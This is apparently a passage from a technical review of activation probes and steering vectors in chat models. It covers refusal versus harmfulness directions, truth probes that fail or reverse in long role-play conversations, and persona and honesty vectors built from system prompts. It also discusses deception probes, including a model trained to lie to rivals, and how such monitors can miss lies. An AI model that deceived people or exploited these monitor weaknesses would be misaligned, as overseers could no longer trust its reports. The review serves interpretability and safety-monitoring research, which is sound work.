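A positive score means the exception lies closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last content token, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless requests mostly had negative ones, so the activations grouped requests by harmfulness. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped requests by whether the model refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the last content token and all the post-instruction tokens. The last content token was the only one where the activations grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

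The accepted harmful requests are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers collected them separately for each position. For the last content token, they could use requests that the model accepted when the post-instruction tokens were missing, including some it would refuse under the full template. The last template token required requests that the model accepted under the full template. AdvBench contains hardly any of these, so the researchers drew on Sorry-Bench, a broader collection. Those requests may lie closer to the harmless ones because they are less plainly harmful. The refused harmless requests don't have this problem, and they show the same reversal.

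The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the last content token and a refusal direction at the last template token. For both, they mainly contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it accepted, so the main difference between the directions is the token at which they were extracted. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them was around 0.1. They call this low because activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and activations of accepted ones −0.14. But those figures compare activations with a direction, so they're only a rough guide to what counts as low between two directions. Split-half cosines would be a better guide. Noise alone could reduce the cosine between two estimates of the same direction to 0.1 only if it made up about 90% of each estimate's squared length, which seems unlikely for directions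 that change the model's behaviour.

In Llama 3, counting refusals would not have revealed the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made the model refuse 94% of them at the best layer, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

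### The reply-inversion test

To test whether the directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues changed the task so that a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. They put "User wants to" before each request and added a question after it: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A vector that makes the model treat the request as harmful should turn "No" into "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave "No" in place.

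In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model start answering "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the post-instruction tokens, because it had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they restricted it to the earlier tokens. Adding a vector at the last few tokens can directly affect the first word of the reply, so some of the contrast between "Certainly" and "No" may come from the difference in placement.

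In another experiment, they extracted directions from several positions and added each one to the same tokens, those before the question. Each direction was the mean for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last content token changed the most answers to "Certainly". This is better evidence that the extraction position matters, though it doesn't entirely settle what each direction represents. A vector extracted at a content token may work better at content tokens simply because it resembles the activations that normally occur there.

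Two extractions labelled "refusal" can therefore capture different concepts. One researcher may contrast harmful and harmless requests in bare text and read the last token, which is a content token. Another may run the same code on the same requests with the chat template, so that the last token is a post-instruction token. The first is likely to get a direction closer to harmfulness, if the findings from templated prompts also hold for bare text, and the second is likely to get one closer to refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched only the post-instruction tokens for their refusal direction, so their method couldn't have selected a direction from the last content token.

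Harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it accepts can be used to check whether a probe tracks refusal or harmfulness. A probe that tracks refusal gives high scores to the first group and low scores to the second, while one that tracks harmfulness does the opposite.

### How information reaches the template tokens

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied where the last position gets its information about a request's harmfulness. They used six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. When a request was harmful, many attention heads at the last position attended less to the request and more to the post-instruction tokens. In one head of Llama 3 8B, attention moved from the noun "tea" to the label "assistant".

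Attention weights don't show how much a token influences the result, so the researchers also swapped information between runs. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its attention heads took from one region of the prompt with information from the same region of a harmless prompt. They left the other region unchanged and measured the effect by projecting the final activation onto a compliance direction. Swapping information from the post-instruction tokens in just a few heads raised compliance considerably. Swapping information from the request's own tokens had little effect, and in most models the effect remained much smaller than that of the post-instruction tokens when the researchers included more heads.

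The request still matters, because the post-instruction tokens already contain information from it when the last position attends to them. When the researchers swapped only the request's tokens, the post-instruction tokens still carried information from the harmful original. Information about the harm thus seems to reach the last position mostly through the post-instruction tokens. These tokens influence the model's reply so directly that a direction extracted there plausibly reflects the decision to refuse.

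Template tokens also matter for chat behaviour more generally. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 using a crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of directions that reconstructs the activations of both models. Each entry has one vector per model, and an entry is chat-only if its base-model vector has almost no length. Of the chat-only entries, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

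The researchers then fed the base model's activations into the chat model's remaining layers, but kept the chat model's own activations at the template tokens. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 dictionary entries halved this gap for the second to tenth tokens of the reply, and keeping the template activations reduced it at least as much. A substantial gap remained, so other tokens must also carry some of what chat training changed. The experiment covers only one layer of a small model.

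### Reading from a header inserted into the reply

A researcher can also add the post-instruction tokens again later in the conversation. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted replies every 25 tokens, up to 500, and inserted the assistant header, the tokens that normally introduce the model's turn. They recorded the activation at one of the inserted tokens and, for comparison, at the last token of the reply so far. They trained probes to distinguish harmful conversations from benign ones.

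The probes on header tokens reached more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data across several model families and beat the probes on the last reply token at every layer. Probes on the label "assistant" often did best, sometimes better than those on the header's final token, while probes on an inserted line break did much worse. The last template token is therefore not always the best one, which fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that the best position varies between models.

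The 99.5% comes from probes applied to the request and up to 500 tokens of the reply, so it does not apply to the end of an ordinary prompt. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, harmful and benign conversations were mixed together immediately after the prompt and separated only as the replies grew longer. The validation set is also less varied than its 60,000 examples suggest, because they come from about 3,000 conversations. However, the probes worked without retraining on four other sets of harmful requests, so they can't have learned only the peculiarities of the original data.

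Zhang and colleagues interpret the header signal as the model's own assessment of harmfulness, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the post-instruction tokens mainly encode refusal. An inserted header often causes the model to refuse, so the probes might partly be detecting an upcoming refusal. Refusal can't be the whole explanation, because a distilled DeepSeek model refused less reliably after the insertion but its probe still flagged nearly all harmful replies.

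The two results may also differ because the researchers used different measures. Zhao and colleagues' clustering score depends on the largest differences between activations, while a probe trained on 600,000 labelled examples can also detect small but consistent ones. Refusal could therefore dominate the activations at the header while a probe could still detect harmfulness there.

### Separating context from position

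None of these studies extracts a direction from the same requests with and without the template in one model and compares the results. To do this, a researcher needs three directions:

- $r_B$, from bare text at the last content token
- $r_C$, from the templated prompt at the last content token
- $r_T$, from the templated prompt at the last template token

The cosine between $r_B$ and $r_C$ then measures the effect of the tokens before the request, and the cosine between $r_C$ and $r_T$ measures the effect of moving the read position. If she only turns on the template and reads the last token each time, she compares $r_B$ with $r_T$, which mixes the two effects.

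The mixed comparison can be misleading. Suppose $r_B$ and $r_C$ have a cosine of 0.9 (about 26 degrees), and $r_C$ and $r_T$ have a cosine of 0.3 (about 73 degrees). The angle between $r_B$ and $r_T$ can then be anywhere from 47 degrees (a cosine of 0.69) to 98 degrees (a cosine of −0.15), depending on whether the second rotation partly undoes the first or adds to it. From that cosine alone, she could not tell that most of the change came from the read position.

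A fourth condition, in which the bare request has no user header before it but is followed by the post-instruction tokens, would show whether the header also matters at the last template token. If the direction at that token agrees with $r_T$, the header has little influence there. A difference would be harder to interpret than agreement, because this input is unusual for a chat model.

The researcher should compute the cosines at every layer and compare them with the split-half ceiling for each direction. She should also probe and steer with $r_B$ under the template, and compare the results with those from $r_C$ and $r_T$, each used at the position where it was extracted. Including the two kinds of exception would show whether a rotation also turns a harmfulness direction into a refusal direction.

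The tokens also need checking, both for a duplicated start-of-text token and for merges between the request and the template. In a plain-text template, the tokenizer may merge the request's full stop with the line break that follows, so the last content token differs between the two conditions even though the request's text is the same.

### Choosing a read position

The last content token suits a probe for detecting harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them. Zhao and colleagues built such a probe from the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the three models had refused. It also correctly classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% of those accepted by Llama 3 and 54.6% of those accepted by Qwen2. The harmfulness scores changed very little when the researchers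 trained the models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests.

Directions extracted at the last content token depend strongly on which harms the researcher includes. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, whereas the equivalent average for refusal directions was 0.89. The detector also did badly on unfamiliar material. The Qwen2 version found only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts in an OpenAI moderation dataset, depending on the category. Adding around 50 examples from the category being tested raised this to between 83% and 95%. A probe built at this position therefore needs examples covering the full range of harms it will be used to detect.

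Of these positions, only the last content token exists in text without a chat template, so it is the natural choice for comparisons with truth directions extracted from plain statements or with a base model run without a template.

The last template token is a better choice for predicting or changing what the model is about to do. Much of the information behind a refusal seems to collect there. Reading before the answer may also require fewer examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from prompts with an instruction but no answer letter stabilised faster than those from prompts that included the letter. With 10 pairs of examples, agreement for the vectors without the letter was already above 0.95 on most datasets. That study used multiple-choice questions, so refusal directions may need more examples.

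The disadvantage of this position is that it varies with the template's settings and the model family. Researchers should specify the exact token and also test the other post-instruction tokens, particularly the role label.

Averaging activations over the reply makes sense for properties that the request doesn't determine, such as tone or language, and it reduces the influence of any particular word. For harmfulness, a direction extracted from the template may already work on the reply. Leong and colleagues applied probes from the last template token of Llama 3 8B to the first 50 tokens of replies. Probes from the middle layers classified the replies as harmful or harmless with fairly high accuracy at all of these positions.

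Averaging activations over the reply has a serious drawback for refusal, because refusals contain apologies and stock phrases. The difference in means includes this wording as well as whatever led the model to refuse. Averaging over a long reply can also hide what happens at its start. Minder and colleagues found that the gap between their base and chat models' predictions was more than three times as large over the first few tokens as over the whole reply. A monitor that needs the reply also can't stop the model before it begins to answer.

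If the model writes its own replies, a new template or system prompt may also change the text whose activations are averaged. To compare directions between two conditions, researchers should therefore prefill the same replies in both and average over the same number of tokens.

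## Moving a truth direction from bare statements to conversations

Researchers usually extract a truth direction from a model's activations at the final full stop of short true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A developer who wants to catch a chat model's false answers has to apply that direction to conversations, where a question comes before the claim, other remarks may follow it, and there may be many earlier turns.

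Some probes trained on bare statements transfer part of the way to conversations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of those statements, on question answering and on prompts that included outside information. But not every model in the study had a consistent truth direction, and the more capable models did better.

When a transfer fails, the direction may have rotated, or all the scores may have shifted past the old threshold. The direction may also never have represented truth, only something that coincides with truth in bare statements. In that case, the probe may still detect that feature correctly in conversations but appear to fail because the researcher checks it against truth labels.

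### A question around the statement

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared two prompts in four instruction-tuned models. One was the statement alone, and the other placed the statement between the line "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a probe at every layer for nine tasks, covering facts about cities, counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") and arithmetic.

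In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions from the two wordings had low cosine similarity to each other in the early and middle layers on every task. For simple, negated and paired city facts, they were almost at right angles. For counting and arithmetic, the similarity rose in the last layers. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low similarity, because directions from four ways of asking a question agreed closely with one another.

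The old probes often kept working despite the low cosines. On simple and negated facts, AUROC fell sharply only at certain layers, and on arithmetic it declined without collapsing. On counting tasks it dropped a lot throughout. A shifted threshold can't explain any of these drops, because it wouldn't change AUROC. For the city facts, probes trained under the question did well, so rotation probably caused the drop there. On the hardest tasks, the native probes were weak too. For arithmetic with three operations, the native probe reached only 0.59 at layer 25, so there was little signal for a transferred probe to detect.

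The two prompts also end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop, and the cosines hardly changed. This rules out punctuation as the cause, but not the position where the activations are read, since the full stop still comes after "Answer". In a more informative control, they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", so that the prompt ended with the statement's own full stop. The direction was then again very similar to the one from the bare statement.

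The question therefore changes the direction little when the researcher reads activations at the end of the statement. Most of the divergence appears when she reads them after "Answer", where the model is about to give its verdict. Prompts that replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." but kept "Answer:" also gave directions with low cosine similarity to the bare-statement direction, though not as low as the questions did. A prompt with "Answer:" and nothing before the statement would show how much the ending changes the direction by itself. Similarly, the directions for harmful requests differed between the last content token and the last template token.

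The question did make the direction more general. A probe trained on bare arithmetic expressions with two operations transferred only weakly to city facts. The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 when both the expressions and the facts were placed within a question. The nonsense sentence did not produce this gain.

The choice of layer matters even for bare statements. Probes trained on affirmative facts at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts, so they ranked nearly every true negated sentence below the false ones. At those layers the direction depends on whether a sentence contains "not". Someone who tests such a probe on dialogue could easily mistake this existing fault for an effect of the dialogue.

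Adding a longer context before a statement produces a similar pattern across layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) gave four models a statement with or without a background passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and instructed them to support or refute the statement. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the difference with the passage and the difference without it. The two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and most closely aligned in middle layers, around layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

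However, this angle doesn't depend on which responses are true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both vectors, so the angle between them stays the same. The angle therefore measures how the difference between supporting and refuting a statement rotates, and the truth direction may rotate differently.

### A lie earlier in the conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, wrote 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three short conversational formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They made a longer version of each format by adding unrelated small talk after the claim. They then made a copy of all six with a fixed closing phrase added, for a total of twelve datasets. The researchers wrote the assistant's lines in advance, so "lie" here only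 means a false claim. They read the activations at the last token of each conversation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations in both models, but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead of bare statements didn't help. A different kind of probe, designed to handle negated statements, also failed on the longer conversations.

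The threshold doesn't explain this failure either, because the researchers subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training or testing, which removes any constant shift. The remaining possibilities are that information about the claim is still present at the last token but along another direction, or that it is much weaker there. When the researchers projected Llama's layer 18 activations for the longer conversations onto the two main dimensions of the short ones, the points formed a much smaller cloud with a different shape, which fits both possibilities.

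The labels may also explain part of the probe's failure on conversations. The researchers label a conversation false because of a claim the assistant made earlier, but they trained the probe on texts that ended with the claim. If the probe's direction tracks the truth of whatever the model has just read, a harmless closing remark should get the same score whether or not a lie came before it. The probe would then be scoring the closing remark correctly, but the researchers would be comparing that score with a label for the earlier claim.

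One remedy is to add a closing phrase that asks the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. When both the short training conversations and the long test conversations ended with this phrase, accuracy improved greatly in every format, though transfer among the short formats got slightly worse. A phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less. Some of the gain therefore comes from reading activations at the same tokens at the end of every conversation, and the rest from asking about truth.

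A developer can append the phrase to a copy of the conversation and read the activation there. The user never sees the phrase, and it can't alter the activations of the text before it. The developer would still need a threshold. Subtracting the average is easy with thousands of conversations in the same format, but a deployed monitor has to classify conversations one at a time. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens acknowledge this and suggest inferring the right average or fitting a threshold for each format.

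### Answers that change sides

Moving the read position past the claim can't explain what happens in longer conversations if the claim itself comes last. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked yes/no questions after conversations of various lengths and read the activation at the answer token, "Yes" or "No". They supplied both answers to every question, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. If $s(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their margin is

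$$M = \sum_i \big(s(q_i, a_i^{+}) - s(q_i, a_i^{-})\big)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. A shift that raises every score equally cancels. So does a shift that raises only the "Yes" answers, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half the questions. A negative margin therefore means that the probe really does rank the wrong answers above the right ones.

The researchers first used a scripted conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives reversed answers to two questions. The margin on basic science questions turned negative. The probe might just have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, so for the later experiments they trained it on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt and labelled them all by the facts.

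The improved probe still failed on some questions after two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. It separated right from wrong answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but the margin between right and wrong answers turned negative on questions about the topic of the conversation.

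The change must be specific to the topic, because a rotation affecting all questions would have worsened the results on the general ones too. In the consciousness conversation, the ranking of the two answers reversed, and both scores also drifted towards the non-factual side. A monitor would therefore have needed a new threshold as well as a correction for the reversed ranking.

The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation. On consciousness questions it fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and on chakra questions from 77.8% to 0%.

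The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as if Gemma had written the replies. The same tokens give the same activations whoever wrote them, but Gemma's own replies might have been worded differently and had a different effect. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages nearly the same, its replies had a similar effect.

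In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Stories had much less effect. The margin barely moved after one about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Adding a final turn to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies, partly restored the margin but didn't make it positive. The reversal was weaker in the 12B model and mostly absent in the 4B one. The study covers only a few conversations, so it can't show how common such reversals are in ordinary use.

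The effect of steering could reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a separate direction, extracted at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the factual answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding it made "Yes" more likely on both topics. It had a similar effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. A wrong label can't explain this, because the test compares the model's answers with and without the added vector and doesn't depend on which answers are true. The experiment doesn't show why the effect reversed, or whether it would also reverse for the factuality direction from the answer token.

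### When the probe is right and the label wrong

The truth of some sentences depends on context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, told models that a picture showed four children playing in water, then used truth probes to score the sentence "The children are wet." The scores generally changed when the description was included, as they should, because the description bears on whether the sentence is true.

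The same may be true of the chakras conversation. If the direction represents what holds within the conversation, or what the character the model is playing would maintain, then a high score for "Yes, chakras have spiritual power" is correct, and the researcher's label, which refers to the real world, is the wrong comparison. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, and the swings during the two-sided argument support it. For consciousness, the label is questionable anyway because it assumes that a language model has no experiences.

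Training on opposite day doesn't exclude this reading, as a comparison of the possible labels shows.

| Context | Answer expected from the model | What holds within the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | matches the facts | matches the facts |
| Opposite day | reverses the facts | matches the facts |
| Chakras conversation, questions on the topic | reverses the facts | reverses the facts |

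The improved probe was trained on contexts like those in the top two rows. These contexts separate the facts from the expected answer, but only a context like the one in the last row would separate the facts from what holds within the conversation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer always match in ally conversations, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two. They are always opposite in rival conversations, where the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer.

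A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test activations, so they still contained information about the true bit. This probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it instead of a judgement about truth. Even so, the result shows that a score far below chance is poor evidence that a model no longer represents the truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth, yet training on all the datasets together gave a direction that worked well on each of them.

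Correct readings of the context don't explain every failure. Schouten and colleagues found that unrelated sentences, and even strings of random characters, could also change their probes' outputs, although neither bears on whether the children are wet. The sun story also fits poorly with the simplest version of the idea, because the existence of a solar civilisation is true within the story, but the model's activations barely changed. Playing a part in a conversation seems to affect the activations more than having a claim in the context, unless the model took the questions after the story to be about the real world.

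A direction may also track how a model holds on to an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether a model's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the user merely asked again, the probe's score rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when it switched from right to wrong. Part of the rise could be a shift common to all second answers, which a new threshold would fix, but that can't explain the fall. Tran links the score to how persistent an answer is. The evidence is limited because the pattern had only some support in Llama-3-8B and didn't hold up on new questions in four other models.

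The right label depends on what a developer wants to catch. If the model represents its claims about chakras as true while making them, a monitor for lies should not flag them, but a monitor for factual errors that doesn't flag them has missed every error. To build a monitor for factual errors, she needs training conversations in which the model has come to endorse something false, with labels that follow the facts.

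## Building the contrast with system prompts

True and false statements are easy to write by hand, but a model's flattering or dishonest replies are harder to write for it. Researchers who want a direction for such a trait often have the model generate the replies under two opposed system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite, and compare the activations. The system prompts are then part of the extraction data, so the two classes differ in their instructions as consistently as they differ in the trait.

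### The persona vector recipe

Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out a widely copied version of this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts it, describes the original steps:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts for the trait, forty questions and a scoring guide.
2. The researchers set half of the questions aside for testing.
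3. The model under study answers each remaining question ten times under each system prompt. With five prompts and twenty questions, this gives 1,000 replies on each side.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores every reply for the trait, and the researchers discard replies whose score doesn't match their system prompt.
5. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply, average the results over the replies on each side, and subtract one side from the other.

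*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the recipe to 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic".

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a narrower contrast to find an honesty direction. In each of their 50 training scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The user then asks about the mistake. The two versions of the system prompt differ only in their last instruction, which tells the model either to admit the mistake or to evade the question.

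### What the difference contains

A vector built this way can contain the behaviour, the wording of the instruction and the state of being instructed. If both sides of the contrast have an instruction, whatever all instructions have in common cancels. The cancellation is probably incomplete, though, because a chat model is mostly honest anyway, so an instruction to lie changes its behaviour more than an instruction to be honest does.

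*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) extracted two vectors for hiding a directive and checked which words in the vocabulary each vector favoured. When reversed, both vectors favoured "System" and words about following instructions strictly. They therefore seemed to represent avoiding any reference to the system prompt, whatever the directive was.

A researcher can measure how much of a vector comes from the prompt by swapping prompts and replies. She takes the replies that the model wrote under each kind of prompt and runs all of them again behind both kinds. Let $m(s,a)$ be the mean activation over reply tokens when the system prompts come from side $s$ and the replies from side $a$. The ordinary vector splits exactly into two parts:

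$$m(+,+) - m(-,-) = P + A$$

$$P = \tfrac12\big[m(+,+) - m(-,+) + m(+,-) - m(-,-)\big]$$

$$A = \tfrac12\big[m(+,+) - m(+,-) + m(-,+) - m(-,-)\big]$$

$P$ is the effect of changing the prompt while the reply stays the same, and $A$ is the effect of changing the reply while the prompt stays the same. $P$ mixes the wording of the instruction with any intention the model forms because of it. $A$ mixes the behaviour with the length and vocabulary of the replies, which *AmbiSteer* (2026) identifies as a risk when comparing different replies.

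Successful steering doesn't show which part of a direction produces the effect. Herbster and colleagues' direction raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2% on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A vector that represented only "I have been told to be honest" might do the same. Their classifier also had trouble with text that contained no instruction to be honest or dishonest. In Llama, activations from ordinary benchmark prompts fell around the honesty threshold or on the dishonest side of it. Contrasting two instructions doesn't determine where text without either will fall, so a monitor needs a threshold set using ordinary conversations.

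### Four remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce the confound by reading only reply tokens, filtering the replies and paraphrasing the prompts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), *Persona Matters* (2026), *Neural Transparency* (2025) and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) all combine these three remedies in some form. Researchers can also remove the system prompt before recording the activations.

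| Study | Prompts per side | Read position | Replies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Vectors* | 5 | average over the reply | trait score matches the prompt |
| *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* | 5 | average over the reply | all |
| *Behavioral Couplings* | 5 | average over the reply | those that follow the prompt |
| *Persona Matters* | 5 | average over the reply | at least 50 out of 100 for both trait and coherence |
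| *Neural Transparency* | 5 | average over the reply | trait score above 50 on the positive side, below 50 on the negative |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 8 | first reply token, or average over the reply | at least 50 out of 100 for both trait and coherence |

**Reading reply tokens** keeps the instruction's own words out of the average. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) instead reads the final token of each persona prompt, before the model has shown any personality. One of these prompts is an instruction to use "a lively and sociable tone". Reply tokens can still attend to the system prompt, though, and averaging over more of them doesn't help if the prompt influences all of them in the same way.

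Filtering removes replies in which the model didn't follow its instruction, but it can also leave the two sides with different questions. If the model often refuses to be rude about illness, for example, filtering removes medical questions from the rude side but not the polite side, so the vector also encodes the topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if both its positive and negative replies pass the filter.

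Filtering out replies that disobey the instruction doesn't separate the instruction from the behaviour, because the two match in every remaining example. Researchers should keep the discarded replies, in which the model was told to lie and didn't or was told to be honest and lied, as a test set. Those replies can show whether a direction tracks the instruction or the behaviour.

**Paraphrasing** the prompts and averaging over the pairs reduces the effect of wording peculiar to one prompt. If each pair adds an independent random vector of typical length $\sigma$, the random part of the average over $K$ pairs has a length of about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, which is 45% of $\sigma$ for five pairs. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of words that recur in every pair, such as "honest" and "dishonest". *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model wrote the prompts and found only small differences in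 how well the vectors steered Llama-3-8B. This doesn't show that the vectors were similar, since Braun and colleagues found that quite different vectors can have similar average effects.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also uses subtraction. It takes the vector extracted from a model that has the trait and subtracts the vector extracted from a model responding to a user who has it. This should partly cancel anything that comes from merely mentioning the trait.

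**Removing the system prompt** is the only one of the four that prevents it from influencing the recorded activations. The researcher generates replies under the two prompts, then runs the model again on each question and reply without the system prompt. *Neural Transparency* instead stores the activations from the runs that include the system prompt. Herbster and colleagues' formula for the averaged activation lists only the user's message and the reply, so they may have removed the system prompt or left it out of the notation.

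If a lie looks just like an honest mistake, removing the instruction may leave no sign of dishonest intent in the model's input. The vector then captures only what is visible in the text.

### Which source texts give usable steering vectors

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this disadvantage in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They built steering vectors for 20 targets in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The targets included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using many emojis, refusing and talking nonsense. They built each vector from 16 source texts, varying only the texts' content and where they read the activations. They put their instructions in a user message instead of a system prompt.

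A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. The table gives the average success rates over the three models.

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The answer-only texts gave the weakest vectors, even though they visibly contain the behaviour. Removing the instruction and question cut the success of averaged vectors by more than half. This drop probably overstates the effect of removing only a system prompt, because the answer-only texts also lack the question. The averages for texts with an instruction also include the instruction's tokens, which an average over the reply would leave out.

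These rates are all inflated because each is the best over many combinations of layer and strength. When the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, vectors from the last token of the instruction and question still beat averaged answer-only vectors by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that steering works best with activations from just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that included it. But the comparison also switched from reading the last token to averaging over tokens, so including the answer may not explain the whole gap.

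This result seems to conflict with *Persona Vectors*, which compared read positions and settled on averages over the reply. Ye and colleagues suggest that replies can work for personas because a cheerful answer usually continues cheerfully, so most of its tokens also come just before more cheerful text. They also took averaged vectors from texts with an instruction and answer, and removed the component along a direction extracted just before the behaviour. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. Before the removal, the averaged vectors in Qwen had been slightly better than those from the last token of the prompt, so the best read position isn't the same in every model.

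The researchers then improved the contrast with a method called tail subtraction. They took the activation for a prompt containing an instruction, three worked examples, a new question and the opening of its answer, and subtracted the activation for the same question and opening alone. This raised the success rate of mean vectors to 86.3% in Gemma, 54.6% in Llama and 72.5% in Qwen, compared with 60.1%, 34.8% and 58.4% for an ordinary contrast with neutral instructions and examples.

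Tail subtraction matches the question and the opening exactly, which may explain the gain. But the subtracted text has no instruction, so the whole effect of being instructed stays in the vector. That effect confounds a probe, but it might help a steering vector. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) found that vectors read at the last instruction token made a model follow both system and user instructions more closely, but so did random vectors at sufficient strength, which is a reason for caution about this interpretation.

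### The choice of prompt in deception probes

The confound is a bigger problem for a probe than for a steering vector, because a probe has to work on text that wasn't produced by instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of system prompts affects deception detection.

They adopted a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the researchers write the reply in advance. A statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" appears once after a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be honest, and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers train a linear probe to identify the prompt from the reply's activations. They leave out the last five reply tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true. Because the replies are identical, this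 design captures only the prompt effect, $P$.

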